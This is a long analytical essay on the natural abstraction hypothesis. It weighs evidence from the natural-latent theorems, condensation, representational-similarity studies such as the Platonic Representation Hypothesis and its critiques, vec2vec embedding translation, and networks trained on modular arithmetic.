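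This looks like the kind of failure that Wentworth called canonical, since the environment and senses were the same but the training pressure was different. He would presumably reply that solving one maze doesn't require general capabilities. Halvagal and colleagues tested something more general by training agents on one Atari game and moving them to another. The earlier training mostly helped DQN, but mostly gave PPO no benefit or made it worse. This fits the idea that grouping places by the structure of the world makes a mind more capable, but the researchers describe the link as a correlation. DQN did badly, however, when it moved from *Space Invaders* to *Pong*, where the symmetry runs in a different direction.

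The measurements show which places a network stores similarly, but they don't show what information it lacks, since a simple translator might still recover DQN's grouping from PPO's network. The same researchers found that the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grouped places by best move however they described the maze. It also grouped places by equivalent position when the researchers drew the maze as a tree, but not when they listed its connections. Researchers should therefore try several descriptions before concluding that a model lacks an abstraction.

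*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) came closer to testing the capability condition. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities, and the seven tasks included calculating distances, angles and areas. Park gave small language models only arbitrary city numbers and the answers, never the coordinates. He then scored the models from 0 to 1 on *representational similarity*, which is how alike two systems' internal encodings of the same inputs are.

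Models trained on a single task often differed a lot, with similarity scores between tasks as low as 0.48, even excluding a task that no model could learn when trained on it alone. When Park trained each model on two tasks, every pair he compared scored above 0.84. Models with no tasks in common also became much more alike, averaging about 0.85. All the models processed the same number of training examples, so longer training doesn't explain the increase in similarity.

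This result favours Wentworth. Different goals produced different encodings when each model had one narrow task, but the encodings converged when the tasks were broader, as one would expect from his reply to Harwood. A sceptic can point out that every task in this world depends on the same two coordinates, so the models had little else to converge on. They also shared one architecture and one kind of input.

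The experiment also doesn't test discreteness, because Park's score doesn't change when you rotate an encoding. A model that stored ω and *T* separately would score a perfect match with one that stored (ω + *T*)/√2 and (ω − *T*)/√2.

A further experiment was less favourable to convergence. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on data about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the new data included the distance task, the model mostly failed to place the cities on its existing map. Errors in reading off their positions were nearly ten times larger than when the new data left out distances. A model trained on the invented cities from the start did not have this problem. Evidently, a network with a good shared abstraction won't necessarily apply it to new things, at least when it learns about them through further training.

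### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would combine Park's separate tasks with a much richer world and more varied minds. Researchers could simulate a harbour town with tides, weather, machinery and animals, and calculate its main summaries before training any systems. They would train 360 systems, using five random starting states for each combination of four sets of sensors, six families of goals and three architectures. The families of goals would have no tasks in common, but each would be broad enough to reward general skills.

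To measure capability, a separate team would write 200 new tasks without knowing which concepts the researchers planned to look for. Each system's score would be relative to the best result anyone could achieve with its sensors. The researchers would then count how many concepts a simple translator could carry between each pair of systems. Let *M* be the average percentage of concepts that it carries over successfully. For the most capable quarter of the systems, they would calculate

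*r* = (*M*<sub>different</sub> − *M*<sub>untrained</sub>) / (*M*<sub>same</sub> − *M*<sub>untrained</sub>)

"Different" pairs have different goals, sensors and architectures, "same" pairs differ only in their random starting state, and "untrained" pairs provide a baseline. If the percentages are 58, 70 and 10 respectively, *r* is (58 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 0.8.

| Measurement | What Wentworth's view predicts | What Harwood's view predicts |
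|---|---|---|
| *r* among the most capable systems | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Change in *r* as capability rises | A clear increase | Little change |
| Effect of giving two capable systems the same goals | Small | Large |
| Abstractions of the weaker systems | Different subsets of one discrete set | Whatever suits each system's goals |

Neither Wentworth nor Harwood has agreed to these predictions or chosen exact thresholds. A value of 0.5 would be lower than Wentworth expects and higher than Harwood expects, and it would suggest that the world and the similarity of the minds both matter.

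The experiment could still mislead if only systems with similar goals became capable. Harwood would then say that similar goals explained the convergence. Wentworth could say that systems with unusual goals had failed to become capable because they didn't use the natural abstractions. Revealing some goals late, as in Wentworth's example, would help by giving systems with very different final goals a reason to develop general skills.

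Sceptics should also get to build their own systems, since Harwood suspects that, for any given abstraction, he could create a mind that lacks it. Defenders could publish a list of 50 abstractions in the simulated town, and sceptics could try to build systems that pass the capability test without them. To rule out brute-force simulation, each system could be limited to ten times the computing power of an ordinary one. A single success would prove little, but a method that worked for most of the list within that limit would be very strong evidence against convergence.

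## Do the theorems on natural latents make the hypothesis testable?

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell worked out the conditions that guarantee a translation between the internal variables of two minds that make the same predictions. No experiment can refute their theorems, but the conditions are precise enough that an experiment could measure whether they hold.

### Mediation and redundancy

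A *latent variable* is something a mind adds to its model of the world to explain what it observes. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a box. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁,*X*₂|Λ) = *P*(*X*₁|Λ) *P*(*X*₂|Λ).
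- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Each chunk of gas contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help you predict a distant one. Either condition is easy to meet without the other, since a complete description of both chunks satisfies mediation and a constant satisfies redundancy.

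Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, Alice's variable satisfies redundancy, and Bob's satisfies mediation. Then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Given any value of Bob's variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal Alice's variable, so they always equal each other. If they could still take more than one value, they would sometimes differ, because they are independent. So each value of Bob's variable allows only one value of Alice's. If both variables are natural latents, the argument works in both directions, so each determines the other.

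If Alice wants this guarantee for every variable that Bob might use to explain the connection between the parts, she has to use a natural latent. Bob could memorise *X*₁, which satisfies mediation because *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂ to someone who already knows *X*₁. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also memorise *X*₂ instead, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ as well.

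In the same example, the theorem does not require Bob to have a concept of temperature. He might only have memorised the motion of every molecule in one chunk, and a researcher could still calculate the temperature from his memory.

Real systems meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε<sub>med</sub> be the information that the two parts still share when you know Bob's variable, and let ε<sub>red</sub> be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that either part leaves. The theorem then becomes

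*H*(Λ<sub>Alice</sub>|Λ<sub>Bob</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves this kind of bound with a few lines of algebra. Roughly, if you know Bob's variable, learning *X*₁ as well removes some of your uncertainty about Alice's variable and leaves at most ε<sub>red</sub>. The amount removed is at most ε<sub>med</sub> + ε<sub>red</sub>, because *X*₁ reveals at most ε<sub>med</sub> about *X*₂, and *X*₂ determines Alice's variable to within ε<sub>red</sub>.

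### A coin with two possible biases

A bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 40% of the time and the other 60%. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of equal size. The kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly, because once you know the kind, the first batch gives you no information about the second. Whether it satisfies redundancy depends on the size of the batches.

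| Flips per batch | Wrong guesses about the coin from one batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch | Theorem's bound | Information the batches share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 0.75 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 100 | 2% | 0.083 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.84 bits |

The coin holds only one bit of information, so a bound of 1.5 bits rules out nothing. With batches of 100, the bound implies that any variable that fully explains why the two batches resemble each other would let you guess the coin with an error rate of at most about 8%.

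The coin is the same in both rows, so an experimenter can sometimes create a good natural latent just by using larger parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this. They treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two blocks of 500, because their bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* adds that two or three parts are enough to establish that two agents' latents match. Grouping the data this way is mathematically legitimate, but experimenters testing the hypothesis have to fix the blocks before anyone looks for the latent.

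A looser condition, *weak redundancy*, requires only that you can recover Λ when any one part is missing. With 20 batches of ten flips, you can't reliably identify the coin from one batch, but you can from any 19. According to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, weak redundancy gives a weaker theorem, which guarantees only that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's variable and some randomness.

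If the coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, no finite number of flips would reveal the bias exactly, but flips can reveal a coarser variable more reliably. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips and ask whether most flips in a batch are heads. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the other, so by their theorem the coin's bias determines that answer to within about 0.12 bits. *$500 Bounty Problem* makes a similar point about a coin with its exact bias printed on a label. The label's first binary digit, which shows roughly whether the bias is above 50%, is a natural latent over two batches of flips, but the full label is not.

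The full label does qualify under an older definition, the *stochastic* natural latent, which only requires that each batch add no information about the label once you know the other batch. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good one of the stricter kind does too. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it.

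A year later, Lorell posted a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He produced it with the help of AI models, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. The proof guarantees a strict natural latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one, and contributors soon reduced the factor to 96. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest the true factor is about 2. At 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a strict one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That bound is almost useless for a yes-or-no variable, which carries at most 1 bit, so anyone working with noisy data needs a much smaller factor.

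### Two bits without a natural latent

Some systems have no natural latent. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, so they share about 0.53 bits of information. All four combinations of values can occur, so *f*₁(*X*₁) always equals *f*₂(*X*₂) only if both functions are constant. But conditioning on a constant leaves the bits correlated, so a constant fails mediation.

Three minds could predict these bits equally well using different variables. One treats the first bit as the original and the second as an unreliable copy. Another treats the second as the original. The third imagines a hidden fair bit, from which each observed bit differs about 5.3% of the time. In all three cases the observed bits are independent given the mind's variable, but no mind can work out another's variable exactly from its own. If most of the world were like this, distant parts could share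 plenty of information without any guarantee that minds could translate each other's concepts.

You can always find an approximate natural latent if you tolerate enough error. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, shows that two simple candidates are always available, a constant and a copy of one of the parts. The better of them has a total error of

min[*I*(*X*₁;*X*₂), *H*(*X*₁|*X*₂), *H*(*X*₂|*X*₁)]

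For the two bits, the constant has an error of 0.53 bits and the copy has an error of 0.47 bits. Gillen searched numerically for the best latents in one family of distributions. The best strict latents were hardly better than the constant and the copy, and they switched from the copy to the constant as the correlation weakened.

A small error proves nothing by itself, because even a variable that never changes can have one. With batches of ten flips, such a constant has a total error of only 0.07 bits, because the batches share little information. The identity of the coin has an error of 1.5 bits, which makes it a much worse natural latent than the constant. With batches of 100, the constant's error is 0.84 bits and the coin's is 0.17. A researcher who claims to have found a natural latent should therefore report how much smaller its error is than the errors of both simple candidates.

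### What could turn out to be false

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires three things that the theorems don't establish. Real systems must contain good natural latents, those latents must match human concepts, and trained models must meet the theorems' conditions. Observations could count against any of the three.

For real systems, researchers would look for the best latent over each pair of distant parts. An exact natural latent requires some quantity that always has the same value in both parts, much like the constraints in the Telephone theorem. If many pairs shared a lot of information but had no latent clearly better than a constant or a copy, the world would resemble the two noisy bits, and the hypothesis would lose its main mathematical support. A failure in one set of variables wouldn't be conclusive, because a different description of the same parts might have a better latent.

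Whether natural latents match human concepts is harder to test, because there may be too many natural latents. Adragna illustrates this problem with a collection of dogs. "Dog" may be a natural latent over the whole collection, but the dogs in any subset share other properties, such as having three legs and grey fur, and twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. The uniqueness theorem applies only once you have chosen the parts, so it can't explain why people have a word for dogs but not for grey three-legged ones. Showing that "dog" is a natural latent is therefore weak evidence for human-compatibility. A test would have to compare human concepts with other groupings of the same data. If the human concepts scored no better as natural latents, that would count against the claim that people use them *because* they are natural.

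Wentworth and Lorell accept part of this. They write that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

Trained models may fail the theorem's conditions in several ways. The theorem assumes that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the two parts, and it allows for error only in mediation and redundancy. Suppose Bob is an AI system that can predict individual coin flips from the motion of the thrower's hand. His probabilities differ from Alice's, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that his model contains her variable. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts, so researchers could restrict the test to parts of the world that people and the AI system predict equally well. But there may be fewer such parts the further a system surpasses people.

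A neural network also has no labels showing which of its internal quantities are its latent variables. Researchers could pick one layer and measure how much information the two parts still share given the layer's state. Together with the redundancy error, this bounds how much uncertainty about Alice's variable can remain once that state is known. Suppose the bound is 0.17 bits but the researchers' best translator leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty. The theorem still holds, so either the two sets of predictions differ, the measurements are wrong, or the translator has missed information in the layer. The last possibility is serious because the theorem doesn't limit how much computation a translation can require.

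Passing the test can be just as uninformative, because a layer that retained all 100 flips would pass. Convergence requires the network to pick out the natural latent and discard the rest, and the theorem doesn't show that it will. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it to. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system with a narrow internal channel should tend to send it through that channel. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system with unreliable inputs should tend to track it.

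An experimenter could test both ideas by training networks to predict one batch of flips from another through a channel of adjustable width. As the channel narrows, the networks should lose the order of the flips before they lose the share of heads. If they kept storing the order even when doing so made their predictions worse, that would count against the first idea. To test the second idea, the experimenter could randomly corrupt some of the flips during training and check whether the share of heads became easier to find inside the network.

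### Searches in data and networks

Nobody has yet carried out a decisive search for natural latents in real data or in trained networks, though there are several ideas for how to do it. Wentworth and Lorell pointed out in 2025 that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset, because it only requires finding three variables where any two are independent given the third. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes looking for a small variable that is as informative as possible about every part, which is probably easier than computing mediation and redundancy directly.

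Wentworth's experiment on image-generating networks came closest to a direct test. He calculated how different chunks of an image changed when he slightly altered a network's inputs. Chunks that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few directions of change and were otherwise roughly independent, as the hypothesis predicts. The ways a given image could vary were also roughly the same for two networks trained on the same data. But he regarded this as rough testing rather than a check of carefully derived predictions. The experiment also revealed little about the networks' internals, because networks that work very differently inside can produce the same images.

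In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy by training networks to separate the information that two sources share from the information unique to each. Their measure generalises *Gács–Körner common information*, the most information a variable can contain if it can be calculated exactly from either source. They recovered meaningful shared factors from images and videos, and measured the shared information accurately in datasets where they knew the right answer. An exact natural latent exists only if the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information. For the two noisy bits, the common information is zero and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A search for natural latents could compare these two quantities in real data.

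*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a related method that searches for simplified causal models using low-level measurements, without an expert first guessing the high-level variables. The method was tested on synthetic data and on a small neural network with a divisibility task. The factors it found in the network had an average correlation of 0.80 with one expected concept. On another measure, two more concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, while negative controls scored at most 0.14. The low scores are hard to interpret because the network may have used a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. A search for natural latents would face the same difficulty.

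### Condensation

Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, is another formal account of when minds should share concepts. Abram Demski's review, also titled *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks answer a fixed list of questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise how much text the clerk has to fetch. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations belong in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise the clerk would fetch the equations twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects.

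In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables with lengths in bits. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must approximately correspond.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* shows that a natural latent is a special case of condensation, in which a single notebook holds everything the parts share. The two theories differ when some parts share information that others lack. Suppose three instruments measure a gear whose speed ω and temperature *T* vary independently. The first shows ω, the second shows both ω and *T*, and the third shows *T*. There is no natural latent over all three instruments, because only a constant can be worked out from the first alone and also from the third alone. Comparing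 the first two instruments would give ω and comparing the last two would give *T*, but you would have to know which pairs to compare. Condensation produces both variables, with ω in a notebook tagged for the first two instruments and *T* in one tagged for the last two.

Condensation also makes a stronger prediction about discreteness here. If either notebook holds a mixture such as ω + *T*, the clerk has to fetch unnecessary information. If capable minds with these instruments regularly stored mixtures, that would count against condensation as an account of how minds form concepts. But if every part of the gear reveals both quantities, both theories identify only the pair (ω, *T*) as a whole, so neither establishes discreteness.

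Its guarantee is also looser, because each of Alice's notebooks need only be a function of Bob's notebook with the same tags *together with* his notebooks that have those tags and more. For example, if *T* is in a notebook that the clerk always fetches, Bob can write ω + *T* in a more specialised notebook where Alice writes ω. Anyone who has fetched both of his notebooks can subtract *T* to recover ω.

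Some systems don't condense well. One example is three bits, two of them random and the third equal to 1 exactly when the other two differ. No two of these bits share any information, so a shared description doesn't help, but describing each bit separately takes three bits when two would be enough. Under weak redundancy, however, the state of all three is a natural latent, because any two of them reveal the third.

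Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thought. It penalises fetching information but not computing with it. He finds the rule that clerks fetch every tagged notebook artificial, though Eisenstat's results depend on it. A mind that would rather look up a stored answer than work it out from general principles might therefore organise its knowledge quite differently.

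## Does similarity between AI models support the hypothesis?

The theorems on natural latents don't establish which variables a trained network will use. Finding that out takes experiments, and many of the experiments so far compare AI models with one another. These comparisons are evidence only about convergence, since AI models could all be alike and still have concepts very different from ours.

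### Shared neighbours

A neural network turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that you can treat as a point in space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different goals, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a model trained on enough of either should learn the same underlying reality.

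You can't compare a vision model's numbers directly with a language model's, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model placed close together. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images the vision model placed closest to it, and the ten captions the language model placed closest to the image's own caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten neighbouring images, the image scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across images.

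Two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The highest score Huh and colleagues found was only 0.16 out of 1, so on average between one and two of the ten neighbours matched. They asked whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain, and left the question open.

Huh and colleagues put more weight on the trend. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and the ones that agreed more also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues think part of the reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Park's city maps fit that explanation. Huh and colleagues also limited their claim in advance to systems that do well at many tasks, a restriction much like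 Wentworth's capability condition.

The choice of score affects the result. Huh and colleagues first tried a standard measure called CKA, which takes account of the distances between all the items, and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, because the exact distance between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible and they reported the change openly, but they chose the new measure after seeing the weak result. They also searched every pair of layers and kept the best match.

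Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. Certain learners then arrange their embeddings so that the inner product of two items equals, up to a constant,

log [ *P*(*a*,*b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

This ratio compares how often *a* and *b* occur together with how often they would by chance. If umbrellas and puddles each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50. The ratio is the same in the pictures and the sentences, so both learners end up with the same arrangement.

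Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly covers only observations that lose no information. This is a serious gap for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about which information minds discard. A proof that assumes no information is lost can't explain why two minds would discard the same information.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation that they are converging to the probability distribution over events. It argues that this distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

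### Correcting for chance

Bigger models may score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. With some measures, including CKA, wide embeddings look similar by chance when there are few test items, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the best score will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if none of the layers are related.

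Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer went with their own descriptions, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated embeddings would rarely exceed. If the real score is *s* and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17.

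Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are increasingly similar in which items are near each other, but not in the distances between items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

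*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the result to suggest that some of the reported alignment is spurious correlation. This is fair for the measures that use all the distances, but the correction hardly changed the neighbour scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more narrowly that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap. That is mostly right after the correction, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

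*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises a deeper difficulty, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a model responds to horses, and would also respond to a cow on a dark night. It might represent "horse", or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". If the test set contains no cows in the dark, two models could agree on every item even though they have different concepts, and no correction for chance agreement would detect the difference. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in actual tasks, which would at least include cases where the two concepts lead to different behaviour.

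### A larger test set

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For a photograph of a red hatchback, the set might contain only a few other vehicles, so two models will match it to the same ones because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, by adding up to 15 million captioned images to the set.

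| Images to search among | Score for ten neighbours | Score by chance | Score for one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.01 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | Less than 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models with the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the harder search doesn't fully explain the collapse. But a score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not the issue, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

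When they always compared the nearest 1% of the test set, the agreement between images and text held steady as the test set grew. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%. On this reading, it measured agreement about broad categories, and so did Gröger and colleagues when they found that neighbour scores still showed agreement after the correction.

Missing information explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions for a separate set of photographs, and agreement improved, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They then compared how the two types of model ordered all the distances between images. Over the whole set, agreement was only 51–58% of that between two good vision models, but within a single category, such as one breed of dog, it was 77–85%. The higher relative agreement within categories is slightly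 at odds with their conclusion that the models share coarse structure and differ in the fine detail.

Huh and colleagues also predicted that stronger language models would continue to become more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues checked this prediction against newer models, and it did poorly. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two of the original paper's measures, which are closer to plain text prediction. Using the same vision model throughout could have limited the scores, though alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

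This evidence counts more heavily against the Platonic hypothesis than against natural abstraction. Abstractions leave out detail, so agreement on a few broad features and disagreement about the rest is roughly what a defender of natural abstractions might hope for. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the others. But no defender had predicted these numbers. If coarse agreement is to count for the hypothesis and fine disagreement is never to count against it, defenders have to say beforehand at what level of detail they expect models to agree.

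Inferring anything about concepts from neighbours is also a problem because two models can represent the same variables and still have different neighbours. For example, a vision model and a language model might both represent a car's make and the direction it faces, but the vision model gives direction three times as much weight as make, and the language model does the reverse. For a given car, the vision model's nearest neighbour is then a different make facing the same way, while the language model's is the same make facing another way. The models score zero for neighbour overlap on this car, even though they represent the same two variables.

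A high score can also mislead. Like Park's score, this one stays the same when you rotate an embedding, so even a perfect match would not establish discreteness. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", and the meaning of the hypothesis depends heavily on which transforms are allowed. The paper also describes methods that assume representations are sparse, meaning only a few features are active for any one input. This kind of assumption can distinguish separate variables from mixtures, so it is much closer to what a test of natural abstractions needs.

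A more informative experiment would start with a list of variables, such as direction, make, colour and material, and captions that mention all of them. Researchers would then use a simple translator to look for each variable in both models. If both models have every variable and differ only in how much weight they give each one, the low neighbour scores don't count against convergence. If the language model is given thousands of captions that say "facing left" and still has no variable for direction that a simple translator can find, the models' abstractions really do differ.

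### Translating without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding way to compare models. Its program, vec2vec, translates one text model's embeddings into another's. It learns how the two spaces correspond from a million embeddings from each model, made from two separate sets of passages, so it never gets the same text embedded by both.

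Both models' embeddings must have the same irregular shape for the program to match them without being told which ones correspond. If each model's embeddings formed a ball, every rotation would fit equally well and the program would pair up texts at random.

Vec2vec learns to map embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that this network classifies as genuine. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back must also return roughly the original, and texts that were close together must stay close. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the main components, the share of exact matches for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero. Training was also unstable, so they trained vec2vec several times and kept the best run.

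The most quoted measure of the translations is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The translations reached 0.92 in the main results. But a high score can be misleading, because a simpler method reached 0.85 on one pair of models while matching almost no texts correctly. The better measure is how often a translated embedding is closer to the embedding of the right text than to that of any other.

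Even that needs some care, because three of the models were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings matched 99–100% of the time without translation. The next table leaves out such pairs and shows the range and median of exact matches for the rest.

| Test | Texts to choose from | Exact matches | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% | 98% |
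| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 96% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | About 13% |
| To or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 8,192 | 0–72% | 20% |

Picking the right passage from 8,192 candidates 98% of the time would be close to impossible unless the two spaces had nearly the same shape. Jha and colleagues call this compelling evidence for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". It is stronger than the original because it includes the claim that a translation between the spaces can be learned in practice, but it is narrower because it covers only networks with the same objective and the same type of input.

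Koepke and colleagues include vec2vec among several results that people often cite as evidence for convergence. They object that these results come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic data that mixes images and text. The last two rows of the table give this objection some support, because translation got much worse on medical records and on CLIP. For most pairs, though, translation was still far better than guessing, which would succeed about 0.01% of the time on 8,192 texts.

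Both sets of passages also came from the same collection, questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, so the similarity between the models' embeddings might partly reflect that collection. Researchers could test this by giving vec2vec one model's embeddings of encyclopedia articles and another's embeddings of, say, court judgments or private letters. If vec2vec could still translate between them, the shared structure would come from the models rather than the collection. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the method needs the two sets of embeddings to be distributed similarly, and they might differ only in which subjects were common.

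### Networks that do clock arithmetic

Researchers can study small networks more closely, because they can sometimes work out the whole calculation a network performs. One well-studied task is learning a *group operation*, a rule for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock or performing one shuffle of a pack of cards after another.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks on several such operations in 2023. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order. *Natural Abstractions*, which Chan also worked on, lists this among the evidence against strong versions of universality. It also describes the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, image networks often develop similar circuits, but separate training runs of BERT generalised differently to new tasks.

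A clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, shows what "different representations" can mean. A network can place hour *a* on a circle at an angle of *ka*/7 of a full turn, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3. To add two hours it adds their angles, and then it gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7)

This is largest when *c* is the right answer. All three values of *k* work perfectly, and real networks tend to use several at once.

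With *k* = 1, the nearest neighbours of hour 0 are hours 1 and 6. With *k* = 2 they are hours 3 and 4, and with *k* = 3 they are hours 2 and 5. So an hour has no nearest neighbours in common between two networks that use different values of *k*. A translator that uses only weighted sums would also show no relation between the networks. Yet the double-angle formulas turn the circle for *k* = 1 into the circle for *k* = 2 exactly.

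| Question about two networks, one with *k* = 1 and one with *k* = 2 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do they give the same answers? | Yes |
| Do they follow the same procedure? | Yes, both add angles |
| Do they choose from the same list of features? | Yes, a list of three |
| Do they use the same feature? | No |
| Do they agree about which hours are close together? | Not at all |

Whether these networks "converge" depends on which version of the hypothesis is being tested. They fit the claim that minds learn subsets of one small, discrete set of abstractions. They come much closer to contradicting the unique abstraction hypothesis, and the only evidence they provide for it is that translating between them is easy.

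For more complicated groups, researchers don't even agree on which procedure the networks use. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda thought that their networks turned each element into a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that networks trained on permutations instead sort them into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues offered a more complete account, intended as a step towards unifying the two. If it is right, the networks may share more than either earlier description suggested. A judgement that networks use the same algorithm can therefore change even if no one trains a new network.

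A defender of natural abstractions can say that a network that only adds hours is far too narrow to count. I think a better reply is that the task doesn't favour any value of *k*, because doubling every number on the clock leaves the rules of addition intact. Researchers could add a task that does favour one value, such as saying whether two hours are next to each other on the dial, which is easiest with *k* = 1. If networks trained on both tasks still ended up with more or less random values of *k*, the structure of the world would have less influence on what networks learn than the hypothesis requires.

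### The shared-data explanation

Models might agree because their training data comes from the same people. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, and language models learn from what people write, often about the same dogs, chairs and weddings. Two models that learned the statistics of this material would agree about a lot, whether or not its categories were natural. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad agreement they found.

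The people who build the models are another shared influence. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often want AI systems to reason as humans do, and that they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Both preferences could make models more alike, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

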